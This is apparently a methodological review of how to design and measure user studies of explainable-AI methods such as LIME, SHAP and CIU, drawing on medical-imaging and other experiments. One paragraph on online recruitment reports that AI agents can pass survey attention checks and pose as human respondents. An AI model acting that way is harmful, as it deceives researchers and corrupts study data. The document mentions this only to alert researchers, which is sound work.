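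To measure how much the display matters, researchers have to test every method in every format. In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, the CIU group averaged 14.90 correct decisions with yellow outlines, and the SHAP group averaged 13.40 with green and red patches. The experiment could have added two groups, one seeing SHAP with yellow outlines and the other seeing CIU with green and red patches. If the new SHAP group averaged 14.90 and the new CIU group 13.40, the display would account for the whole difference, and if those scores were reversed, the method would. The CIU software has an option to show patches that count against a class, so the extra conditions look feasible. But three methods in two formats would need six groups, so 60 participants would leave only ten people in each.

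### SHAP and Occlusion-1 in charts and text

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, in a partly crossed experiment. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, keeps the others fixed and reports how much the prediction changes. Both methods explained the output of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer.

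One fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, had an estimated risk of 31.9%. In the Occlusion-1 explanation, difficulty swallowing raised her risk by 30.8 percentage points, and her age raised it by 28.7 compared with a baseline age of 40. The six effects in the explanation add up to about 108 points, far more than the total risk, because each describes a separate change. This could confuse anyone who expects the effects to add up to the total.

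The researchers tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half of each sample also saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. Each person judged one low-risk and one high-risk patient with each of their two explanations, in random order. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it.

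The table shows how much higher the ratings were for Occlusion-1 than for the SHAP chart, with p-values in brackets.

| Occlusion-1 format | Public, understanding | Public, trust | Students, understanding | Students, trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both formats combined | 0.45 (0.001) | 0.44 (0.003) | 0.58 (0.004) | 0.38 (0.042) |
| Chart | 0.04 (0.847) | 0.39 (0.066) | 0.51 (0.088) | 0.57 (0.035) |
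| Text | 0.80 (0.001) | 0.46 (0.009) | 0.67 (0.008) | 0.23 (0.345) |

Members of the public felt they understood the SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts about equally well, and gave higher ratings only when Occlusion-1 came as text. They also rated the text higher than the Occlusion-1 chart (p = 0.030). The apparent preference for the simpler method in the combined figures may therefore be due to the format. A study that had compared only the SHAP chart with the Occlusion-1 text would probably have attributed an effect of the format to the method.

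Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. Their evidence for this is good for the public's sense of understanding, but weaker for the public's trust and for the students. The public's trust rose by similar amounts with the chart and the text, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.414). Among the students, format made no significant difference to either rating.

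Participants also had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options. Members of the public did no better than chance with either method, so those who felt they understood the text better may not have known what its numbers meant. The students did better than chance only with Occlusion-1, and neither sample did significantly better with one method than the other.

The missing condition is SHAP as text, which Rago and colleagues left out because they thought any readable version would misrepresent the method. This seems too pessimistic. A sentence such as "difficulty swallowing accounts for 10 points of the difference between this patient and the baseline patient" would be close to what their chart already showed. Without that condition, the experiment can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much as it helped Occlusion-1.

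### Colour and detail in X-ray heatmaps

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, kept the explanation method the same and varied the design of its heatmaps. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists used an AI to help them look for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. One group saw heatmaps in the usual red and blue gradient. The other saw red maps when the AI had found a fracture and blue maps when it had not, with stronger colour for more important areas. Each doctor saw nine maps from the network's last layer, which marked broad areas, and nine from the layer before it, which marked finer details.

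Accuracy was 4.9 percentage points higher with the usual colours than with maps coloured by the AI's answer (adjusted p = 0.001), although doctors in an earlier study had told the researchers that colouring by answer would be more intuitive. The gap was 9.7 points among doctors with less experience. Accuracy was also 4.1 points higher with finer maps than with broader ones (adjusted p = 0.044). Most designers use the last layer, which produces the broader maps.

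The colour result is also confounded, because the group with the usual colours read the AI's answer in words, while the other group had to infer it from the colour of the map. The doctors who saw the usual colours may have done better because of the words.

The statistics are also doubtful. Famiglini and colleagues enlarged their data by resampling the 16 doctors' scores, which can make chance differences look reliable. The difference between finer and broader maps, 4.1 points, lies outside its 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 5.9. The overall colour difference of 4.9 points is smaller than the difference for either finer maps (8.3) or broader maps (5.6), though it should be their average if each type made up half the cases. The experiment is a good reason to test colours and levels of detail before a study, but not to assume that these choices are best.

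### Content and product

Equalising the displays can go too far, because a method's natural display is part of what it offers. Someone who chose CIU for a loan system, for example, would probably want its utility values and its answers to "why not?" questions. An experiment that shows CIU's output only as a yellow outline tests a version that few people would choose for that purpose.

Researchers therefore need to decide whether they are testing if a method's content helps people or if the finished product does. If they want to know whether Shapley values are a good way to explain a prediction, they are testing content and should give all the methods the same display. A hospital deciding which software to buy needs a test of the finished product, in which researchers should show each method in its best display, with settings chosen by someone who knows it well.

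In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, SHAP had a different display from LIME and CIU, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the explanations' content. CIU lacked the features that its developers consider its main strengths, so the experiment didn't compare the methods at their best either.

Sokol and Vogt suggest that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation needs only computational checks, and that user studies should concentrate on new displays and new types of explanation. The fraud experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Analysts took an average of 50.3 seconds per purchase with LIME and 43.0 with TreeInterpreter, a significant difference. Both methods used the same template, so the content of the explanations seems to have affected how quickly analysts worked.

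### When developers test their own method

CIU's creator was one of the researchers behind the capsule-endoscopy result. That doesn't make the result wrong, but research on other methods suggests that developers' comparisons tend to be too favourable to their own method. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique for data in which one outcome is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall. The exception was the only study whose researchers had registered their plan in advance.

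New methods may be better than old ones, so a fair test of developers' claims has to compare their results with other people's. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* made this comparison for methods of processing biological data. New methods beat older ones in 94.7% of comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but in only 64.3% of comparisons by neutral researchers. This suggests that the new methods were better on average, but by less than their developers reported.

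*A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes how this can happen without dishonesty. Developers adjust their method to the data they use while building it. They tend to accept poor results from a competing method but look for a bug when their own performs poorly. The work on the bowel pictures fits this description. The developers added the inverse option when standard CIU proved inadequate, but reported LIME's failures with its default settings. They did say that comparing methods was not their main purpose, and Knapič and colleagues later used a different version of LIME with chosen settings.

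Psychotherapy researchers call a similar problem allegiance. According to *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, it is hard to control because double-blind trials of psychotherapy are impossible. Studies of explanations are easier to blind because the software produces the highlights before anyone takes part. Neither the participants nor the person supervising the session needs to know which method is being shown or who invented it, and an analyst can compare groups labelled A, B and C before learning which is which. Knapič and colleagues had one of the researchers supervise the survey, and they don't mention any blinding.

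Blinding can't correct researchers' earlier choices of which pictures, settings and incorrect explanations to use. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own treatment. Similarly, specialists in LIME, SHAP and CIU could each choose the settings and display for their own method, while a separate team chooses the cases and runs the experiment.

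Replication by outside researchers would also test the earlier choices. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of data-analysis methods and tested each method using the study design from the other method's original paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own original papers, mainly because the data sets were different. Nießl and colleagues point out that bias may not be the only cause, because developers also know their own method best and may have built it for a different kind of problem. A similar test of CIU could use pictures and tasks chosen by researchers who work on LIME or SHAP. A team with no stake in any of the methods could also repeat the capsule-endoscopy experiment with matched displays.

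## Choosing participants, cases and order

Researchers who repeat the capsule-endoscopy experiment with matched displays must still decide whom to test, which pictures to show and in what order. A poor choice on any of these can hide a real benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Recruiting at a university or online

Knapič and colleagues recruited at a university, where people are easy to reach and a researcher can supervise them. But nearly all their participants had a background in science or technology and about half had heard of explainable AI, so they may have found the highlights easier to interpret than most lay people would.

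Choosing among volunteers can make a sample more varied. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), researchers advertised on Twitter and a technology company's message boards, then picked 26 of the 237 volunteers to include people with different levels of machine learning knowledge. All 26 still came from the circles that the advertisements reached.

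Online panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) pay registered members to take part in studies, so researchers can recruit large samples quickly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 people without medical training through Prolific and Facebook groups in about six weeks. Participants judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole.

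Online participants are unsupervised, so researchers add attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads the instructions will get right. Xu and colleagues put such checks in the middle of their study and also removed people who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than 5 minutes per picture. Time limits like these can bias a comparison of explanation methods, because some displays take longer to read. A minimum time would remove more people from the group with the simplest display, including some who were quick because the display was clear. Applying the limits only to pictures without explanations avoids this.

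Attention checks no longer guarantee that a person answered. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, AI agents can pass nearly all the usual checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of such agents on most platforms but attributed 16% of MTurk responses to them. Human participants may also use chatbots to help them answer. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites research in which most MTurk responses suggested such help, while Prolific data seemed comparable to laboratory data. If participants show the bowel pictures to a chatbot, the unaided condition becomes an AI-assisted one, and every explanation will look less useful than it is.

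### Knowledge of the domain and of machine learning

Researchers should record participants' knowledge of medicine separately from their knowledge of machine learning, because they affect different things. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people who know the domain well rely less on explanations of single predictions, since they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works in general. Knowledge of machine learning is more likely to affect how someone reads the display, such as whether they realise that red on a SHAP picture means evidence against a class rather than blood.

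*Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of the bird identification app Merlin, offers a good model for recording participants' knowledge of both the domain and AI. The researchers used a screening survey to sort people into three levels of knowledge about birds and three about AI, then chose 20 participants who together covered all nine combinations.

Researchers can also vary familiarity with the domain without recruiting experts. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 people on a network that classified handwritten numerals, either familiar ones or ones from Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations.

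### From lay people to doctors

Hardly any research has asked specialists about explanations of pictures like those in the bowel experiment. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2024) comes closest, with a survey that analysed responses from 54 medical professionals in eight countries. Each respondent saw ten pictures of the gut, each with a network's prediction of whether it showed a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. Each prediction came with two explanations, one from SHAP and one from GradCAM, which uses a network's internal activity to make a heatmap. Respondents chose the more helpful explanation for each picture.

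When asked which would be useful in clinical practice, 30 participants chose GradCAM, 3 chose SHAP and 14 wanted both. Four would have accepted either and three wanted neither. Several called SHAP confusing or hard to interpret. One proposed using red for disease and green for healthy tissue, apparently misunderstanding the colours, which showed whether an area supported the prediction.

The lay people who saw SHAP's two-colour display in the bowel experiment also took the longest. Complaints about a display therefore probably carry over from lay people to doctors, because medical training doesn't teach anyone to read a patchwork of coloured areas. The survey can't show whether effects on decisions also carry over, because its respondents made no diagnoses and saw neither LIME nor CIU.

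Medical knowledge can also lead doctors to judge an explanation by the wrong standard. Some respondents liked GradCAM because its red area usually fell on the polyp. Hicks and colleagues point out that an explanation is meant to show why the network made its prediction, and the reason may have nothing to do with the polyp. A doctor may therefore reject an accurate explanation of a bad prediction.

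The respondents agreed little with each other about individual pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single respondent's answers was 0.067. Averaging over all 54 respondents raised it to 0.794, the figure that Hicks and colleagues emphasise and call fair. By the standard formula, an average over three doctors would have a reliability of only about 0.18, so the preferences of a few specialists are a poor guide to what specialists in general prefer.

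Xu and colleagues measured decisions, and tested both lay participants and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone saw an AI's diagnosis, and some also saw a heatmap, similar pictures or an explanation written by a language model. Lay people improved most with the written explanations, while physicians improved least with them. However, the differences in overall improvement between types of explanation were not significant.

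Xu and colleagues also report that wrong AI diagnoses misled lay people but hardly affected physicians, which they attribute to the physicians' expertise. This comparison is unconvincing because the tasks were too different. Lay people chose between two answers, while physicians typed in a diagnosis and got only 11.5% right unaided, so their accuracy could not fall much. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only on cases where the AI was right (p = 0.037).

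Other findings on clinicians are mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013).

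Lay participants are useful for narrowing the options, even if their results can't predict how doctors will do. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes paired studies, one with experts doing a real task and one with lay people playing blackjack. The expert study had only two groups, but the lay study had eight, which let the researchers add an inaccurate model and a condition without explanations. A hospital could similarly test many displays on lay people, then ask its doctors to test only the best one or two.

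### People whom studies leave out

Of the 79 user evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. Only three discussed accessibility, mainly colour blindness. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that at least 2.2 billion people have impaired near or distance vision.

Peixoto and colleagues held a session with two blind people and one with low vision, who tried LIME and SHAP explanations of traffic forecasts using charts with text descriptions. All three said the simplified versions gave them a better overall understanding than the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when a screen reader read out the row headings. A session with three people is too small to establish which format is best, but it can reveal problems that sighted participants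 would never encounter.

Blind people won't be diagnosing bowel images, but a bank may refuse them a loan, so an experiment on loan explanations that uses only charts and sighted participants can't show whether the explanations work for everyone entitled to one. People with red-green colour blindness may be unable to tell SHAP's green and red patches apart, so researchers should either ask participants about their colour vision or choose other colours. Hicks and colleagues admit that they hadn't considered this until a respondent raised it.

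### Pictures that are too easy

Without highlights, the groups in the bowel experiment averaged 87% to 89% correct on the 16 pictures, so none could improve its average by much more than two pictures. With highlights, the CIU group's median was 16. This is a ceiling effect, in which most people score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a very helpful one. The CIU group's average rose by 0.60 correct answers out of a possible 1.70, and the LIME group's rose by 0.20 out of a possible 2.05. Harder pictures might have widened or closed that gap.

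The usual remedy is a pilot study, in which a few dozen other people judge many pictures unaided. Researchers can then choose pictures that people get right about 75% of the time on average, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With 16 pictures, people would get about 12 right unaided, which leaves room to improve by about four. Some pictures will have seemed hard in the pilot only by chance, and scores on these will rise in the main experiment even without explanations. The main experiment therefore still needs its own unaided condition.

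Using only hard pictures would create another problem, because most frames in a real examination are easy. An explanation can't improve an answer that is already right, but it can distract people or slow them down. A balanced set of easy and hard pictures, with separate results for each, would show both this harm and any benefit on hard pictures. Bleeding and normal pictures should be equally hard. If all the hard ones showed bleeding, an explanation that only made people more likely to answer "bleeding" would seem to improve their judgement.

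### Cases the model gets wrong

If the model is right about every case, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will always look helpful. Xu and colleagues avoided this by giving every lay participant ten cases the AI had diagnosed correctly and two it had misdiagnosed. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each kind of help. The last column gives the change calculated for a hypothetical set of six correct and six incorrect diagnoses.

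| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases, 2 of 12 wrong | All cases, 6 of 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar pictures added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

Written explanations had the best overall result when the AI was wrong in two of the twelve cases, but would have had the worst if it had been wrong in six. This assumes that people would have trusted the AI just as much, which is unlikely if they noticed it was wrong half the time. Even so, the ranking of explanations can depend on how many errors the researchers include. They should choose a number close to the model's real error rate, or report results for right and wrong predictions separately so that readers can reweight them.

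It is hard to find enough errors when the model is accurate. The bowel network was wrong so rarely that 16 randomly chosen test pictures would have about an 80% chance of including no errors. Researchers could deliberately include the few pictures it got wrong, or train a less accurate network for the experiment.

Knapič and colleagues showed every group the same 16 pictures, so differences between the groups can't be due to one group having easier pictures, but the results may depend on that particular set. Xu and colleagues instead drew 12 pictures for each lay participant from a pool of 82, which makes the results less dependent on any one picture. The difficulty evens out between groups when there are hundreds of participants, but it might not with 20 per group, so a small experiment should use a fixed set or rotate several sets through all the conditions.

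### Judging the same pictures twice

Each person experiences every condition in a within-participant design, but only one in a between-participant design. The bowel experiment combined the two designs. Every participant judged pictures with and without highlights, but saw highlights from only one method.

Within-participant designs need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. They also show how much the effect varies from person to person. Of the 76 dermatologists mentioned above, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. Comparing two separate groups of dermatologists would have shown only the difference in averages, and differences in skill could easily have hidden a difference of 2.8 points.

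The disadvantage is that one condition can affect the next. In the bowel experiment, the round with highlights always came second. By then participants had practised and studied each picture once, which could have raised their scores even without highlights. They might also have repeated their earlier answers from memory without looking carefully at the highlights, which could have hidden a benefit. If a second look alone raised scores by 0.30 correct answers, CIU's gain of 0.60 would shrink to 0.30, and LIME's gain of 0.20 would become a loss of 0.10.

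Comparisons between the three methods are safer because all the groups had the same practice. The CIU group's score rose by 0.40 more than the LIME group's, however much a second look helped, although the maximum possible score may have limited both increases.

A fourth group that judged the pictures twice without highlights would measure the combined effect of practice, memory and tiredness. The researchers could subtract that effect from the other groups' gains, but they would need 20 more people, and chance variation in the fourth group's scores would make every corrected gain less certain. Xu and colleagues had everyone judge each picture twice, including the people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. That group gained 4.8 points, and written explanations added another 2.9. But no group repeated the task without any AI, so the 4.8 points combine the effects of the prediction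 and a second look.

Counterbalancing means varying the order, so that half the participants start with highlights and half without. Practice then helps both conditions equally, and no extra people are needed. Counterbalancing doesn't work well when both conditions use the same pictures, because someone who has seen a lesion highlighted will probably remember it after the highlight is gone. Xu and colleagues found evidence of this problem when half of their participants judged each picture first with the AI's help and then with the help hidden. In the second round, these participants were about as accurate as people seeing the AI's help for the first time (p = 0.650 for the difference), so hiding the help evidently did not return them to an unaided judgement.

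Using different pictures in each condition prevents participants from relying on their memory of earlier ones. However, the researchers then need equally difficult sets of pictures, which requires a pilot study, and each person gives fewer answers per condition unless the session gets longer. Because the sets will never match exactly, every set should appear in every condition across participants.

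### A schedule for five conditions

A Latin square is a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. The schedule below combines two Latin squares, one for the five conditions (LIME, SHAP, CIU, unaided and AI-only) and one for the five picture sets (A to E). The three explanation conditions also show the network's prediction.

| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
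|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaided, A | AI-only, C | CIU, D | LIME, E | SHAP, B |
| 2 | AI-only, B | LIME, D | Unaided, E | SHAP, A | CIU, C |
| 3 | LIME, C | SHAP, E | AI-only, A | CIU, B | Unaided, D |
| 4 | SHAP, D | CIU, A | LIME, B | Unaided, C | AI-only, E |
| 5 | CIU, E | Unaided, B | SHAP, C | AI-only, D | LIME, A |

Every participant goes through all five conditions and all five sets, and never sees a picture twice. Across the groups, each condition appears once in each block and once with each set, so if set D is easy, it helps every condition equally.

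The order is still unbalanced. CIU, for example, comes directly after SHAP or AI-only but never directly after LIME. Five more groups can follow the same rows backwards, from block 5 to block 1, so that each condition comes directly after each of the others exactly twice.

Suppose each set has six pictures, three showing bleeding and three normal, with a similar mix of easy and hard ones. The network gets one of the six wrong. The bowel network made about five mistakes on its test pictures, just enough for one per set. Each person judges 30 pictures. With 60 people, six in each of the ten orders, there are 360 answers per condition. Only 60 of those answers concern the network's errors, all on the same five pictures, so conclusions about errors would be tentative.

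Participants also have to learn three kinds of explanation, which takes time and may confuse them. What they learn in one block can help them in the next. If people learned to recognise bleeding especially well from CIU, their later scores with LIME, SHAP and no help would rise too, which would hide CIU's advantage. Rotating the order spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

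Alternatively, the researchers could split the 60 people into five groups of 12 and have each group judge all 30 pictures in one condition. This also gives 360 answers per condition, and nothing carries over from one method to another. But one unusually careless or skilled person would then supply a twelfth of the answers in a condition. The rotating schedule suits an experiment that mainly measures decisions. If the researchers want to know how well each method teaches people to predict the network's output, they should give each person only one method and recruit more people.

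## Measuring accuracy, understanding and satisfaction

A study can record each participant's decision, response time, guess about the model's output, and ratings. An explanation method may do well on one measure and badly on another, so researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

The simplest measure of a decision is whether it was right. With the bowel pictures, people can be wrong by missing a lesion or by raising a false alarm. Researchers can separate these errors by reporting sensitivity, the share of bleeding pictures that people call bleeding, and specificity, the share of normal pictures that people call normal.

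An explanation can make people more likely to answer "bleeding" without making them better at recognising it. Suppose eight of 16 pictures show bleeding, and people unaided correctly judge seven of the bleeding pictures and seven of the normal ones. With highlights, they find all eight lesions but recognise only six of the normal pictures. Accuracy is 14 out of 16 both times, but the second result is much better for a patient with a lesion. Knapič and colleagues report how many decisions were correct and incorrect, but not how many of the errors were missed lesions. Any measure that weights mistakes by their consequences, such as percent dollar regret in the fraud experiment, also needs separate counts of missed cases and false alarms.

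Response time is harder to interpret. People may take longer because an explanation gives them something to think about, or because they can't make sense of it. In the SHAP group of the capsule-endoscopy experiment, participants who took longer to finish the study tended to make fewer correct decisions unaided (a correlation of −0.491), so their extra time wasn't a sign of useful care. Timing each decision instead of the whole session shows where participants spent the extra time. Medians are safer than averages, because one participant who stops to answer the phone can distort an average.

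### Reliance

Overall accuracy can also hide how people use the model's predictions. Reliance is how often a person follows the model, counted separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Over-reliance means following incorrect predictions, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

Suppose people judge 100 pictures with each of two explanation methods, and the model is right about 80 of them.

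| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the model is right (80 pictures) | 70 | 76 |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong (20 pictures) | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

People mostly copy the model with method B, while with method A they catch half of its errors but also reject some good advice. If a hospital used the methods with a weaker model that classified only 60% of pictures correctly, and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 72.5% with method A and 65% with method B.

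Overall accuracy can hide differences in how people decide when the AI is wrong, as it did in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The simulated AI was correct on 75% of the plates. When it was right, people made correct decisions 78% of the time if the explanation showed similar plates and 81% of the time if it listed ingredients. When it was wrong, the figures were 63% and 48%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

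People can agree with a model without relying on it. Someone who answers "bleeding" after the network does may have seen the blood themselves. To separate agreement from reliance, researchers can ask for a decision first, then show the prediction and explanation, and count how often people switch to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. However, the extra step may change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best final decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

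The capsule-endoscopy experiment can't provide any of these figures, because its participants never saw the network's classification.

### Asking people whether they understood

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understood. Knapič and colleagues asked this as a yes-or-no question, and at least 16 of the 20 people in every group said yes, so the answers could differ only slightly between methods.

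The answers also reflect a feeling of understanding, which people can have without much basis. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they understood how the AI had made each recommendation. Those who saw explanations gave an average of 3.84, while those who saw only the recommendation still gave 3.67.

### Spotting incorrect explanations

Testing whether people understand an explanation gives better evidence than asking whether they feel they do. Knapič and colleagues asked participants to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, but only five of the 12 were incorrect, so someone who accepted them all would still score 7.

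Researchers can solve this problem by calculating two rates for each participant. The hit rate is the share of incorrect explanations the participant rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones they reject. The table shows four imaginary participants.

| Participant | Incorrect ones rejected, of 5 | Correct ones rejected, of 7 | Score, of 12 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
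|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rejects only obvious errors | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The difference between the rates is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer, and averages zero for anyone who guesses. The last two participants have the same score but would be useful in different jobs. In a hospital, the one who rejects only obvious errors would accept two in five bad explanations, while the other would catch them all but also recheck some good ones.

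The score on this task equals 7 plus hits minus false alarms. The CIU group's average of 10.25 therefore means that participants rejected, on average, 3.25 more incorrect explanations than correct ones, compared with 1.85 more in the LIME group. Separate counts of hits and false alarms are needed to tell whether CIU helped people find errors.

It is also doubtful whether this task measures understanding of the network, because a participant could do well just by recognising blood and checking whether the outline was in the right place.

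### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests avoid this problem because the right answer is whatever the model predicts, but they are easy to design badly. Showing people the explanation for the case they have to predict may give the answer away, since LIME's display can include the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can also predict its output well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model.

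In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests to avoid both faults. They tested LIME and four other methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose cases so that the network was right on half of them, so knowing the true answer didn't help.

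In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They never saw explanations for the new cases.

In the counterfactual test, people saw a case and the network's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without explanations and then with explanations of the original outputs. Half of the alterations changed the output.

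LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points for the income predictions, from an average of about 71% without explanations (p = 0.014). It raised accuracy by only 0.99 points for the film reviews (p = 0.834). A method that compared each case with a typical example improved the counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points (p = 0.032). No other effect was significant, including that of a display that combined LIME with three other methods.

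One failure shows why LIME helped so little with text. The network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, against a baseline of 0.91. The altered sentence changed three of those words and the network rated it negative, which nobody could have predicted from such small weights.

The result for income is encouraging but not firm. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons and two reached significance, when one would be expected to by chance. They also had no group that took the test twice without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the result, though probably not much, because accuracy hardly changed with most of the other methods.

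In later experiments, Colin and colleagues applied the approach to images, and Baer and colleagues controlled how correct the explanations were, which Hase and Bansal could not do with a real network. A researcher could adapt the counterfactual test to the bowel pictures by blanking out a patch and asking participants whether the network would still output "bleeding". The test should also include other changes, such as blanking out several patches together, to avoid favouring CIU.

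### Satisfaction scales

Knapič and colleagues measured satisfaction with a single rating from 0 to 5. This takes a few seconds, but there are no other answers from the same person to offset a careless one. People may also rate different things, such as how the outline was drawn or how much it helped.

A scale with several items averages out some of this. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published a widely used one with eight statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Users rate whether the explanation:

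- helps them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it.

Researchers still use it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, gave a slightly reworded version to all its participants.

The scale's validation was small, though researchers often call it validated. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which items were essential, and dropped one that many found confusing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Hoffman and colleagues also had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations to check that the scale could separate them. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large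 difference that was not quite statistically significant (p < 0.08). The 42.75 average can't come from the published scale, because eight items rated up to 5 add up to at most 40. The volunteers may have used a longer draft.

For comparison, *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand the features in tabular data, and tested it on 1,440 people. It used one analysis to group related items and another to confirm the grouping.

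Even a well-tested scale may not measure several things separately. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with written explanations for fake-review detection. Their ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so the two sets of questions effectively measured one opinion. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer.

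*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. When 167 lay people rated explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, a single underlying dimension accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their ratings. Asking more rating questions therefore gives a steadier measure of how much people like an explanation, but researchers shouldn't present the understandability ratings as evidence of understanding.

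Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users *feel* they understand the system, and recommend measuring actual understanding separately. They intend their trust scale for people who have used a system for some time, whereas participants asked about trust after a handful of pictures mostly report first impressions.

### When ratings and performance disagree

In the food experiment, similar plates were better than ingredient lists for helping people catch the AI's errors, but neither the prediction task nor the ratings showed this. The 183 people who predicted the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 63% of the people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists.

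The ratings were still a good guide to whether to show explanations at all, but they were misleading about which explanation to show. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation (3.56 compared with 3.17 out of 5) and made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

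The researchers also asked 11 people to make the food decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, like the people who had predicted the AI's answers and unlike those who had made decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. Think-aloud interviews are useful for finding out why a display confuses people, but they are better done separately from the main experiment.

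Explanations can raise users' confidence much more than their understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then predicted its answer to a related question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the accuracy of their predictions rose from 0.614 to 0.634.

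That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a gain small enough to be chance. The change varied by type of question, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, which doesn't support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. People may also have become more confident partly because they considered the questions a second time.

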